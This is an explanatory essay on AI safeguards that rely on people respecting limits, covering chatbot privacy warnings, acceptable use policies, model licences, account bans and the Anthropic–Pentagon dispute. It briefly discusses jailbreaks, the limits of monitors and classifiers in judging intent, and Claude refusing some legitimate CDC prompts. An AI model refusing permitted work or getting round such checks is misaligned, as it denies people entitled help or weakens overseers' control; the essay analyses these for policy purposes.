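# AI safeguards that depend on people respecting limits

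## When a safeguard depends on people respecting a limit

Some AI safeguards protect people only if someone follows an instruction. Companies tell their staff not to enter secrets into chatbots. Developers forbid the use of their models for fraud or weapons. Makers of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software, count on programmers to read commands before approving them, and factories mark off the floor around robots. Industrial safety researchers have argued for decades over how far to rely on such instructions. The same question applies to AI systems, where many of the people expected to follow the instructions are members of the public with no supervisor or training.

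Gemini, Google's AI assistant, is a simple example. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google says that human reviewers, some of them from outside service providers, read part of the data it collects, and it asks users, "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Deleting a chat afterwards does not undo the disclosure, because Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers, but this helps little if the text itself names a client or patient. Protecting such text depends mostly on users following Google's request. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, found that every provider in the comparison reserves the right to have humans read conversations, and that only Gemini warns users of this in the interface.

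Suppose an accountant wants help with a spreadsheet of salaries. Google's request protects those salaries only if she has seen it and remembers it when she pastes the data, perhaps months later. She also has to recognise that the spreadsheet counts as confidential, and be willing to strip out the names or do without the help. If she strips out the names, she has to do it in every tab, including the second one, which she rarely opens. If any of these steps fails, the salaries end up on Google's servers.

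A filter doesn't rely on any of those steps, or on the accountant's memory and goodwill, to keep the salaries from the reviewer. A program on her employer's network compares outgoing text with patterns, such as the format of a bank account number, and blocks any match before it is sent. Filters can still fail, because a merger plan in ordinary prose matches no pattern and an employee can photograph the screen with a private phone.

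Some designs fall in between. *Understanding Users’ Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a study in which computer science students worked through realistic tasks in a simulated ChatGPT interface, with and without a panel that intercepted messages on submission. The panel highlighted text that might be sensitive and offered ways to protect it, such as anonymising it. With a panel like this, users do not need to remember to check their messages and get some help recognising sensitive text, but they still decide what to do about it.

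### Terms

A *limit* is a restriction that somebody asks people to respect, such as a ban on pasting secrets or a zone to keep out of. A *compliance-dependent safeguard* is a protection that fails if those people ignore the limit. A *technical limit*, such as a filter, a lock or an automatic stop, operates whether or not people cooperate. A *crossing* is a single instance of a person going past a limit, by mistake or on purpose.

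The *compliance rate* is either the share of occasions on which people respect a limit or the share of people who always respect it. The two can differ greatly. If every employee uses a chatbot 200 times a year and pastes in a secret on one of those occasions, the rate is 99.5% by occasion and zero by person. One way to measure the rate is a *seeded test*, in which the tester plants a known violation, trap or dangerous item without warning and records what people do.

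A *user* is a person or organisation that operates an AI system or has agreed to its terms. A *bystander* is someone the system affects who has not agreed to anything, such as a pedestrian. An *acceptable use policy* is a developer's list of forbidden uses, which binds users through terms of service or a licence. Google's reviewers read chats partly to deal with violations of its list, the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a model do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. *Foreseeable misuse* is use that goes against the instructions in a way the maker could reasonably have expected. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it similarly, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

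A *protection layer* is one of several safeguards in a row, each able to stop harm if the others fail. *Human error*, by the psychologist James Reason (2000), gives the best-known picture of such layers. It sorts them into those that engineers build, those that rely on people, and those that depend on procedures, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. The picture works best if the holes are unrelated, and *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) accordingly says that engineers who arrange barriers in a chain should aim to make them independent. Safeguards that depend on compliance are often not independent. If one warning appears at login and another beside the text box, an accountant in a hurry will ignore both for the same reason.

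Most safeguards that depend on people respecting a limit, such as instructions and warnings, are what safety engineering calls procedural safeguards. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the literature into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies these categories to AI. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, which for a chatbot could mean running the model on the user's own computer and sending nothing out. Safe fail means that a breakdown leaves the system in a harmless state. For example, a filter that crashes would hold messages back instead of letting them through. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core functionality, and Varshney and Alemzadeh's examples are audits, training and posted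 warnings.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

The distinctions generally used to explain why people cross limits come largely from Reason. A slip is an error in carrying out a sound plan. A lapse is a similar failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. A mistake is a bad plan carried out as intended. In a passage reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason adds that mistakes are much harder to detect and can go unnoticed for long periods. A violation is a deliberate departure from the rule. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, stresses that violators usually intend to break the rule but not to cause the harm that sometimes follows.

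The accountant could leak the salaries in any of these ways. She slips if she pastes from the wrong window. She has a lapse if she means to delete the column of names but takes a phone call and forgets. She could make a mistake by turning off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting and concluding that her chats are now private. Turning it off stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, but Google still holds those chats for 72 hours and may use human reviewers to protect itself, its users and the public. If she submits feedback on an answer, Google also collects up to 24 hours of her preceding chats. She commits a violation if she knows the rule but pastes the file anyway with an hour until her deadline.

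Slips and lapses, mistakes, and violations each need a different remedy. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, because they happen in familiar tasks that people do without concentrating. Better design can make them rarer and less harmful. Training on good procedures does help against mistakes. For violations, HSE recommends designing them out, detecting more of them, making rules practical and explaining the reasons for them. *Errors and violations on the roads* (Reason, Manstead and colleagues, 1990) had already suggested that errors and violations may need different treatment because they may have different psychological origins. A written warning mainly helps against mistakes, because it supplies knowledge the reader lacked. It can do much less to prevent slips, or violations by people who already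 know the rule.

A violation is routine when breaking the rule has become the normal way of working, and exceptional when something has already gone wrong and people improvise. A situational violation comes from the job itself. Reason gives the example of British Rail, which forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. Some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so a shunter who kept the rule could not do the job. Shunters died between the buffers every year. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish work on time if they followed all the rules. Reason concludes that stiffer penalties matter less here than procedures that describe the quickest workable way of doing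 the task. A company puts its staff in roughly the same position as the shunters if it bans public chatbots, supplies no approved one and still expects staff to match the output of people who use them.

This scheme comes from workplaces, and it assumes that the person who breaks the rule wants the same outcome as the person who wrote it. Reason excludes terrorists and saboteurs, and HSE calls malicious violations rare. The assumption holds for the accountant and for some jailbreakers, such as people who jailbreak models for sport, who would fit Reason's category of thrill-seeking violations. It fails for someone who jailbreaks a model to get help with a poison. Making compliance more convenient will not dissuade that person, so the developer has to rely on detection, exclusion and technical limits.

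### Four questions for sorting cases

Four questions help compare cases as different as a pasted password and a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. Who must comply, a user or a bystander? Did that person agree to the limit? Can anyone see when someone crosses it? Does crossing it once do small or irreversible harm?

The answers determine which remedies are available. An employer can train a user and a developer can close a user's account, but neither has similar power over a passer-by. Agreement to a limit provides a basis for penalizing people who cross it. If nobody can see crossings, nobody can punish them or work out the compliance rate. The harm from one crossing determines how high that rate must be. A limit that holds on 99% of occasions is still crossed ten times in every thousand, which may be tolerable if each crossing leaks minor office gossip, but is not if each causes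 a death.

| | Secrets in a chatbot | Jailbreaks | Restricted zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Users, often employees | Users | Workers on a site; bystanders on a road |
| Did they agree? | Usually, through terms of service or an employer's policy | Usually, through an acceptable use policy | Workers yes, bystanders no |
| Can anyone see a crossing? | Seldom: the provider has the text but may not know that it is secret | Often, if the model runs on the developer's servers; rarely, if it runs on the user's own computer | Usually, if sensors or staff are watching |
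| How bad is one crossing? | Often minor, but nobody can take the secret back | Mostly minor; grave in rare cases, such as help with a weapon | Possibly fatal |

Restricted zones have the sharpest split within a single column, because some of the people affected have agreed to the limit and others have not. A factory worker has had an induction and signed for it, but the woman whom an Uber test car struck and killed in Arizona in 2018, as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk, had agreed to nothing. The entry for secrets is hard to classify for a different reason, which is that a harm can be both small and irreversible. A pasted file may never hurt anybody, but it can't be taken back.

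### Safety margin, and what it may consist of

A *safety margin* is the distance between the conditions a designer expects and the point at which harm begins. In mechanical engineering, as Varshney and Alemzadeh explain, it is the difference between the greatest load a structure can bear without failing and the load its designers planned for. The ratio of the two loads is the safety factor. If a bridge can bear 20 tonnes and its designer expects 10, it has a margin of 10 tonnes and a safety factor of 2. Air traffic controllers use a physical margin, a minimum distance between aircraft.

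A bridge that can hold 20 tonnes has a margin of 10 tonnes if the heaviest lorry crossing it weighs 10, but that limit may depend on drivers obeying a sign. If drivers of 18-tonne lorries ignore the sign, the margin falls to 2 tonnes, although the bridge hasn't changed. Similarly, a line painted two metres from the reach of a robot arm provides that distance only while people stay behind it. Once somebody steps over the line, their safety depends on whether a scanner stops the arm in time.

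The part of a safety margin that depends on people's behaviour also tends to shrink. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants who want to strike can do it by starting to follow them that way. Workers look for the least effort and managers press for efficiency, and both pressures move behaviour toward the boundary of what is safe. Safety campaigns push the other way. Technical improvements do not entirely prevent the problem, because people adapt to them. Hansson notes that drivers of cars with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. He thinks nobody can put meaningful probabilities on such reactions to new and untested designs.

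The dispute is over how far a safeguard may rely on other people's good behaviour to prevent harm. Hansson uses the example of a bridge to show how unsettled this is. If the bridge collapses, we blame the engineers, but we have traditionally not held them responsible for people who climb the arches or dive off the side. The argument for giving designers wider responsibility is that they can often solve problems that later users cannot, but no designer can foresee every misuse.

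There are three views on how far the safety of an AI system can depend on people respecting a limit. The first is that makers and employers may rely on clear rules backed by penalties, because people who have accepted a limit can keep to it and should answer for it if they don't. The second is that designers should assume every rule will be broken by someone, and build the system so that breaking a rule does not lead to harm. The third is that designers may count compliance toward the safety margin, but only at the rate at which people have been seen to comply. HSE's list of common pitfalls includes assuming that people will always follow procedures, which counts against the first view. It also includes giving precise probabilities of human failure, usually very low ones, without recording the data or assumptions behind them, which is a problem for careless versions of the third.

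## The case for relying on rules and penalties

The best argument for relying on rules is that filters are bad at judging purpose. Suppose a bank hires a security firm to test its staff. The firm asks a chatbot for an email that looks like a message from the bank's IT department and tells employees to confirm their passwords, then sends it out and counts how many comply. A thief could type the same request and get the same email. A filter that reads only the text has to help both or refuse both. A rule against fraud would apply only to the thief, because it covers how the email is used.

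In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to allow uses that suited the agency's mission and expertise, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A disease agency has reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger, and the wording of a prompt doesn't prove who sent it.

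A rule with a penalty is also fairer than a strict filter, which burdens the security firm and the CDC because of what other people might do. With the rule, most of the burden falls on the people who break it, and they agreed to it beforehand.

A company can also add a rule to its policy with almost no effort, and a short rule can cover a great deal. A ban on anything illegal, for example, covers even harms that nobody at the company has thought of. Technical safeguards take more work to extend. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) points out that a filter for prompts that glorify violence needs different data from a filter for malware, and that developers are less likely to train their models to refuse the rarer kinds of forbidden use.

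For some models, there is little to rely on besides rules and penalties. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer can't read these users' prompts or close their accounts, and users can remove the model's training to refuse requests. The developer's licence still applies to their copies. Klyman expects companies to comply with such licences mostly because of the legal risk, and thinks most other users have no interest in producing forbidden content. But Klyman doubts that a policy changes the average individual's behaviour much, so the argument is stronger for companies than for individuals.

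### How acceptable use policies work

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Such a policy gives the developer grounds to punish users who break it, for example by limiting how many queries they can send or closing their accounts. A model card, the information sheet that comes with a model, may also name unsuitable uses, but it isn't a contract. Developers also train their models to refuse much of what their policies forbid, so many of the refusals users see enforce those policies by technical means.

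Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions in the 30 developers' policies. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, contained six. Twenty-six developers banned misinformation or disinformation, 21 banned content that harms children, and only seven explicitly banned content about weapons. All 30 banned illegal content, so a policy may forbid a use it doesn't list. Klyman suspects that some developers pay more attention to political and reputational risk than to how much harm a use would do.

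Developers that publish their models' weights had an average of 24.5 restrictions in their policies, compared with 20 for developers that don't. One of several explanations Klyman offers is that a ban is less of a burden to a developer that can't enforce it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on these policies.

The policies are also less specific about purpose than the argument for rules requires. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model banned uses related to operating heavy machinery that present a risk of death or injury, which could plausibly include a robotics company's use of the model to turn spoken instructions into commands. Bans on content about illegal drugs apply to charities that try to make drug use less dangerous as well as to dealers. A rule has an advantage over a filter only if it specifies purpose or circumstances, as Google's ban on "tracking or monitoring people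 without their consent" does.

Little was public about enforcement when Klyman wrote. In an earlier post with the same title, Klyman reported that 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies in 2023. By 2024, 10 of 14 disclosed at least some general details, and Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. Anthropic now publishes counts of the accounts it bans, and the rules can now differ a great deal between customers. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for US military work were looser than its commercial policy and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

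### Licences for models that anyone can download

Under a *behavioural-use licence*, a developer lets anyone use and share a model's weights on condition that they avoid certain uses and that anyone they pass the model to accepts the same condition. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued for this approach partly on the ground that a framework for licensing intellectual property already existed, so developers could start immediately. It conceded that such terms would be hard to enforce.

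Many developers have adopted licences that restrict what people use a model for. In January 2024, Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), the main family of these licences, were the second most common type on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024). But *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found them on only 12.1% of models, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences, which have no such restrictions. Several well-known families of models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, had ordinary open-source licences, so someone who objects to a restriction can often pick a model without it.

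Even when a developer attaches conditions to a model, they tend to disappear as other people modify and reuse it. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who shares a Gemma model, or a model derived from one, to include a copy of the licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced how licences change from one model to the models built on it, found that the Gemma licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two open-source licences that contain none of Google's restrictions.

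Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed the same process into finished software. They took popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub, the main code-sharing site, for programs that used them. They analysed the code and kept only the cases in which it ran the model, which excluded programs that just mentioned one in a comment. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the program's files. The two conflicted in 35.5% of pairings, usually because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. Licences written specially for machine learning, which often restrict use, carried over to the program in only 0.4% of cases.

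The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a European Union table of compatible licences to the same pairings, they got 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. They argue that the older tables miss the problem because their designers were thinking of conventional software and didn't account for limits on use. That seems right for behavioural clauses. But the 0.4% is a compliance rate for one duty, passing on the terms, and people who drop the terms haven't necessarily used a model in a way the terms forbid. The search also looked for models by their Hugging Face names, so a programmer can usually still find the original conditions there.

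Most of these crossings are probably mistakes and lapses, in Reason's sense, rather than deliberate violations. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers choose permissive licences out of convenience, habit and limited knowledge of licensing, and their software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs. Penalties are a poor remedy for such errors, and a prompt from GitHub when developers choose a licence might do more. It is also unclear whether anyone could impose penalties. Klyman notes that the legal status of these licences is doubtful because copyright may not cover model weights. Klyman also cites an argument that a model's developers can't sue people who received it from somebody else.

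### Whether penalties deter

A penalty can deter people by being severe or by being likely, and the evidence for likelihood is much more consistent. The criminologist Daniel Nagin came to that conclusion in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, and attributed the effect mostly to the chance of getting caught. A fine of $10,000 that reaches one offender in 1,000 and a fine of $100 that reaches one in ten both cost an offender $10 on average, but the research suggests the $100 fine would deter more people. Nagin reviewed studies of crime and policing, and people may not think about a chatbot's terms of service in the same way.

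If the finding does carry over, it favours running models on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for violations, over releasing weights under a licence. The chance of detecting what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer is close to zero, and harsher licence terms would not change that.

Anthropic's account bans give some idea of how much enforcement a developer can do on its own servers. The company reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic's next report), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic's July 2026 update).

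Misuse did not necessarily grow eightfold in those last six months. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve and for other breaches of its terms. Its report for the first half of 2025 lists only the Usage Policy as grounds for a ban, while the two later reports list other policies as well, so the counts may not cover the same things. A better detector would raise the number even if users behaved as before. One person can also open many accounts, so a spammer who comes back after every ban is counted each time. The count leaves out users who break the rules without being noticed.

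The bans also can't yield a compliance rate, by person or by occasion, because there is no total to divide them by. TechCrunch (2026) reported that Anthropic is thought to have tens of millions of users a month. If so, 11.4 million bans in half a year would be a surprisingly large share of ordinary customers, but I don't know how many of the banned accounts belong to people who open accounts in bulk.

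The size of the figure does suggest that bulk accounts make up a good part of it.

Appeals show how often users are wrongly banned. In the first half of 2026, banned users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. In the second half of 2025, they filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about one for every thirty. Roughly 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both periods, so either Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026 or it became more willing to correct them. Wrongful bans are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence, because users who may lose their accounts even if they follow the rules have less reason to follow them.

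A ban also has little effect on someone who can open a new account in two minutes. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a passport, driving licence or other government ID, and a live selfie. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the checks apply to a small number of cases where activity looks fraudulent or abusive. TechCrunch reported that in June Anthropic added identity checks to its appeals process for what an employee called a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged but not banned outright.

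Identity checks attach the penalty to a person instead of an email address, which makes a ban more severe and harder to escape. They don't help Anthropic notice when someone crosses a limit. They also reduce the fairness advantage that rules have over filters, because an innocent user whose account looks suspicious has to submit a face scan. Some Claude users complained about this on social media as soon as the checks appeared.

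### When the customer is a government

A developer can close a spammer's account, and an employer can discipline an accountant who pastes salaries into a chatbot, but neither kind of penalty works well on a defence ministry. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

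The US District Court for the Northern District of California called these terms "a purely contractual limit". On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The government version had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't read the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. If an analyst had used Claude to search Americans' location records, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or from the department itself.

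In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and the company argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree.

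One serious argument for Hegseth's position is that elected governments make the laws that bind the military, and nobody elected Anthropic. Klyman raised a related worry in 2024, that developers write their policies alone and that no democratic process chose them to decide what is acceptable. There is also a practical argument, which is that a commander can't easily plan an operation around a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

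Anthropic answered that it knew how its models fail and that the department could buy from another vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued on appeal that a government can decline to buy a model it finds unsuitable. This seems the better argument about what a company may put in a contract, though it doesn't settle what a government should sign. Allowing "all lawful uses" also sets a limit that depends on compliance, because it trusts the department to obey the law instead of restrictions in the contract.

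Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government penalized the company that had set the limit, and nobody had to show that the customer had crossed it.

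The designation rested on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. In California, the district court ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the other statute. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably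 agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Winning in both courts would not restore Anthropic's two limits, because the California court accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. This claim fits the California court's account of Anthropic's position fairly well. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it would add technical limits. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and keeps staff with security clearances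 involved. Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later reached the press.

The cloud-only arrangement does look like a real obstacle to building fully autonomous weapons, one of the forbidden uses. OpenAI argues that such a weapon would need a model on the device itself, which the contract doesn't provide for. Surveillance is harder to block, because a classifier faces the same difficulty as the filter that reads the security firm's email. A request to summarise a person's phone records can look the same whether that person is a foreign officer or an American citizen. Wording that OpenAI added on 2 March says the system shall not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, but a classifier can't determine intent from a prompt. OpenAI still depends a good deal on the department to keep its word on that limit.

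OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. To do so, it would have to discover the breach and be willing to give up the customer. Termination would stop further use of the models, but it would not help anyone whose records the department had already searched.

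## The case for designing as if the rule will be broken

Developers ban accounts and employers discipline staff only after somebody has crossed a limit, when salary data, for example, may already be on Google's servers. Safety engineers would rather build the system so that crossing a limit does little harm or is impossible. This approach doesn't assume that most people are careless, because somebody will eventually break even a rule that people nearly always obey.

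### The hierarchy of controls

The standard form of this view in workplace safety is the hierarchy of controls, which ranks ways to deal with a hazard by how well they generally work. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, with the preferred one at the top.

| Level | In a workplace | For salaries in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Have the payroll software produce the report, so that nobody needs to paste salaries |
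| Substitution | Print with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones | Run a model on the company's own computers |
| Engineering controls | Install barriers or ventilation | Filter outgoing text |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and limit access to dangerous areas | Forbid staff to paste salaries, and train them |
| Personal protective equipment | Give workers gloves or respirators | Have the accountant replace names with codes before she pastes |

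The last entry is a loose analogy, but replacing names has the same weakness as a respirator, which protects a worker only if she uses it correctly every time. CDC ranks the top three levels higher because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". They can also be cheaper in the long run. A filter may cost more than a policy at first, but it covers every employee, while a policy needs continuous effort from staff and supervisors.

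Elimination and substitution are often easiest during the design of a product or process, and hardest to add later. This is a reason to give the job to the developer or the employer, who make most of the choices before the accountant arrives. CDC also warns that a substitute can bring new risks. For example, a smaller model on the company's computers might keep the salaries private but get the totals wrong.

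Machine designers must follow a similar order under ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's basic standard on machine safety. *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, sets out the three steps in detail. The first is inherently safe design, such as making the gap between two moving parts too narrow for a finger. The second is safeguarding, such as fitting a guard that stops the machine when somebody opens it. The third is "information for use", which covers warnings, instructions, training requirements and advice on protective equipment. It deals only with the risks that remain after the first two steps, and designers may not use it as a substitute for them.

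ISO uses this order because features of the machine itself are likely to keep working, whereas experience shows that safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and that people may not follow instructions. ISO (2003) gave the same reason in almost the same words. For example, a gap too narrow for a finger protects people even if they forget to keep their fingers out. According to the draft, designers should also expect operators who take the "path of least resistance" or feel pressure to keep the machine running, and should allow for the "relatively low reliability" of training and protective equipment.

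ISO cites experience here rather than data, and CDC ranks controls by their general effectiveness. The order is therefore a good default, but it isn't proof that a particular filter works better than a particular rule.

### Why reasonable people break security rules

Computer security researchers have also concluded that designers should expect people to break rules, partly because breaking them is often reasonable. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviewed 30 people at two companies. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the true share could be higher because the rest left the question blank.

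Many of these people were trying to satisfy conflicting rules. One employee had to change his password every month, so he had to write it down. At a technology company that required individual passwords for group work, staff thought shared ones suited the work better. Staff at a construction company with the opposite policy objected to group passwords for personal information such as email. But the construction workers could see real security threats around them, and they took exemplary care of their own passwords.

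The threat of blame had little effect, because most users hadn't considered that anyone might track them. The one user who had realised tracking was possible used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that those colleagues would be blamed if something went wrong.

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) generalised this kind of observation after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies. In their account, employees weigh the burden of a security rule against how much it seems to help them and the organisation, and they will put only so much effort into security. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the idea, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one and accumulates from task to task. If so, a ban on pasting secrets competes with password changes and encrypted drives for the same limited effort.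 A company might get better compliance with the ban by dropping a less useful rule.

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) weighs the burden of following security advice against the harm it prevents. If an attack causes harm *H* to each victim, and following some advice reduces a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, the advice is worth following only if its yearly burden on the user is less than Δ*p* × *H*. For example, if an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, the average loss is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

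Herley applied this to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim loses 10 hours, the average user loses 2.22 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Herley concludes only that much security advice takes more of users' time than it saves, not that such advice is bad in itself, and recommends retiring old advice and ranking the rest.

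These were consumers, and their banks usually refunded stolen money. The calculation can be different for secrets at work. Say an employee uses a chatbot 200 times a year and would paste in one secret if she never checked. Checking for ten seconds each time takes about 33 minutes a year, or $33 if her time is worth $60 an hour. The checking is worthwhile for the company if the average leaked secret does more than $33 of harm and her checks catch it. But she does all the checking, while most of the benefit goes to her employer and its clients, so she can have good reason to ignore a rule that is worth having.

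Later studies support much of this. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on 126 interviews at an energy company, where 50% of employees shared passwords and 53% had used unencrypted personal USB drives for data they considered sensitive. A survey then gave 1,256 employees a scenario in which a group needed restricted files before a deadline, but correcting the access permissions would take about a week. The most popular answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to the group's mailing list. The people who chose it rated its severity four out of five, so more information about the risk would probably not have stopped them. Hypothetical answers and self-reports are imperfect evidence, but people have little reason to invent violations of their employer's rules.

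Kirlappos and colleagues also mention a company that publicly threatened to dismiss anyone who broke one of its main security rules. If it had carried out the threat, it would have lost half its workforce every month.

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles 2018) tested Herley's claim by having participants manage a simulated bank account with money at stake. They knew the risk of a break-in and chose whether to use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Slightly more than half made the choice that was best for them financially, and they did so more often when the risk was higher. This partly supports Herley, but a large minority chose badly even though they knew the risk, so a fair bargain wouldn't be enough to make everyone comply.

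Employees who feel their employer has broken its unwritten promises to them might ignore even a rule that takes little effort to follow. *The impact of an employee's psychological contract breach on compliance* (2023) found that such employees had weaker intentions to follow security policies, though it measured intentions, not behavior.

This research gives designers good reason to expect that ordinary, well-meaning staff will cross limits. It gives less support for replacing rules with barriers. In the file-sharing scenario, the access permissions were a technical limit, and they led people to do something worse. Kirlappos and colleagues want employees to have more skill and more say in how they apply security to their own work, and Adams and Sasse want security departments to explain their rules and fit them to the job.

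### Cranor's framework, applied to secrets

Lorrie Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) offers designers a procedure for deciding which security tasks to take away from people and how to help with the rest. Designers identify every security task that relies on a person, automate what they can, work out how people will fail at the remainder, reduce those failures, and repeat the process. Suppose the accountant's employer applies this procedure to the rule "do not paste secrets into the assistant".

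To follow the rule, the accountant has to use the company's account instead of her own, recognise which parts of a file are secret, remove them, and check that none are left. She has to do the same for attachments, screenshots and any folder she has connected to the assistant. If she makes a mistake, she has to tell somebody quickly.

The employer then looks for tasks that software could take over. Cranor's example is antivirus software, which used to ask the user what to do about every virus and later began to quarantine infected files by itself. The employer could make the company account the default on work computers, filter out bank account numbers, and give the assistant a copy of the payroll with the names removed. Software has more trouble with judgements that depend on context, such as whether an innocent-looking code name refers to an unannounced merger.

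Cranor's checklist for the tasks left to the accountant covers whether she will notice the message, understand it, remember it, recognise when it applies, and be willing and able to act on it. She read the policy at her induction, so she has probably noticed and understood it. She is more likely to fail months later at recognising when it applies, which Cranor calls knowledge transfer. If every example in her training was a password or a customer list, she may not connect the rule with a salary spreadsheet.

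If she does make the connection, her deadline may matter more to her. She may also be unable to comply, if the policy tells her to anonymise files but nobody has given her a tool for it. If she deletes the names by hand, she can't easily tell whether she got them all, which is how she would miss the second tab. Cranor, borrowing from the design researcher Don Norman, calls this difficulty a gulf of evaluation.

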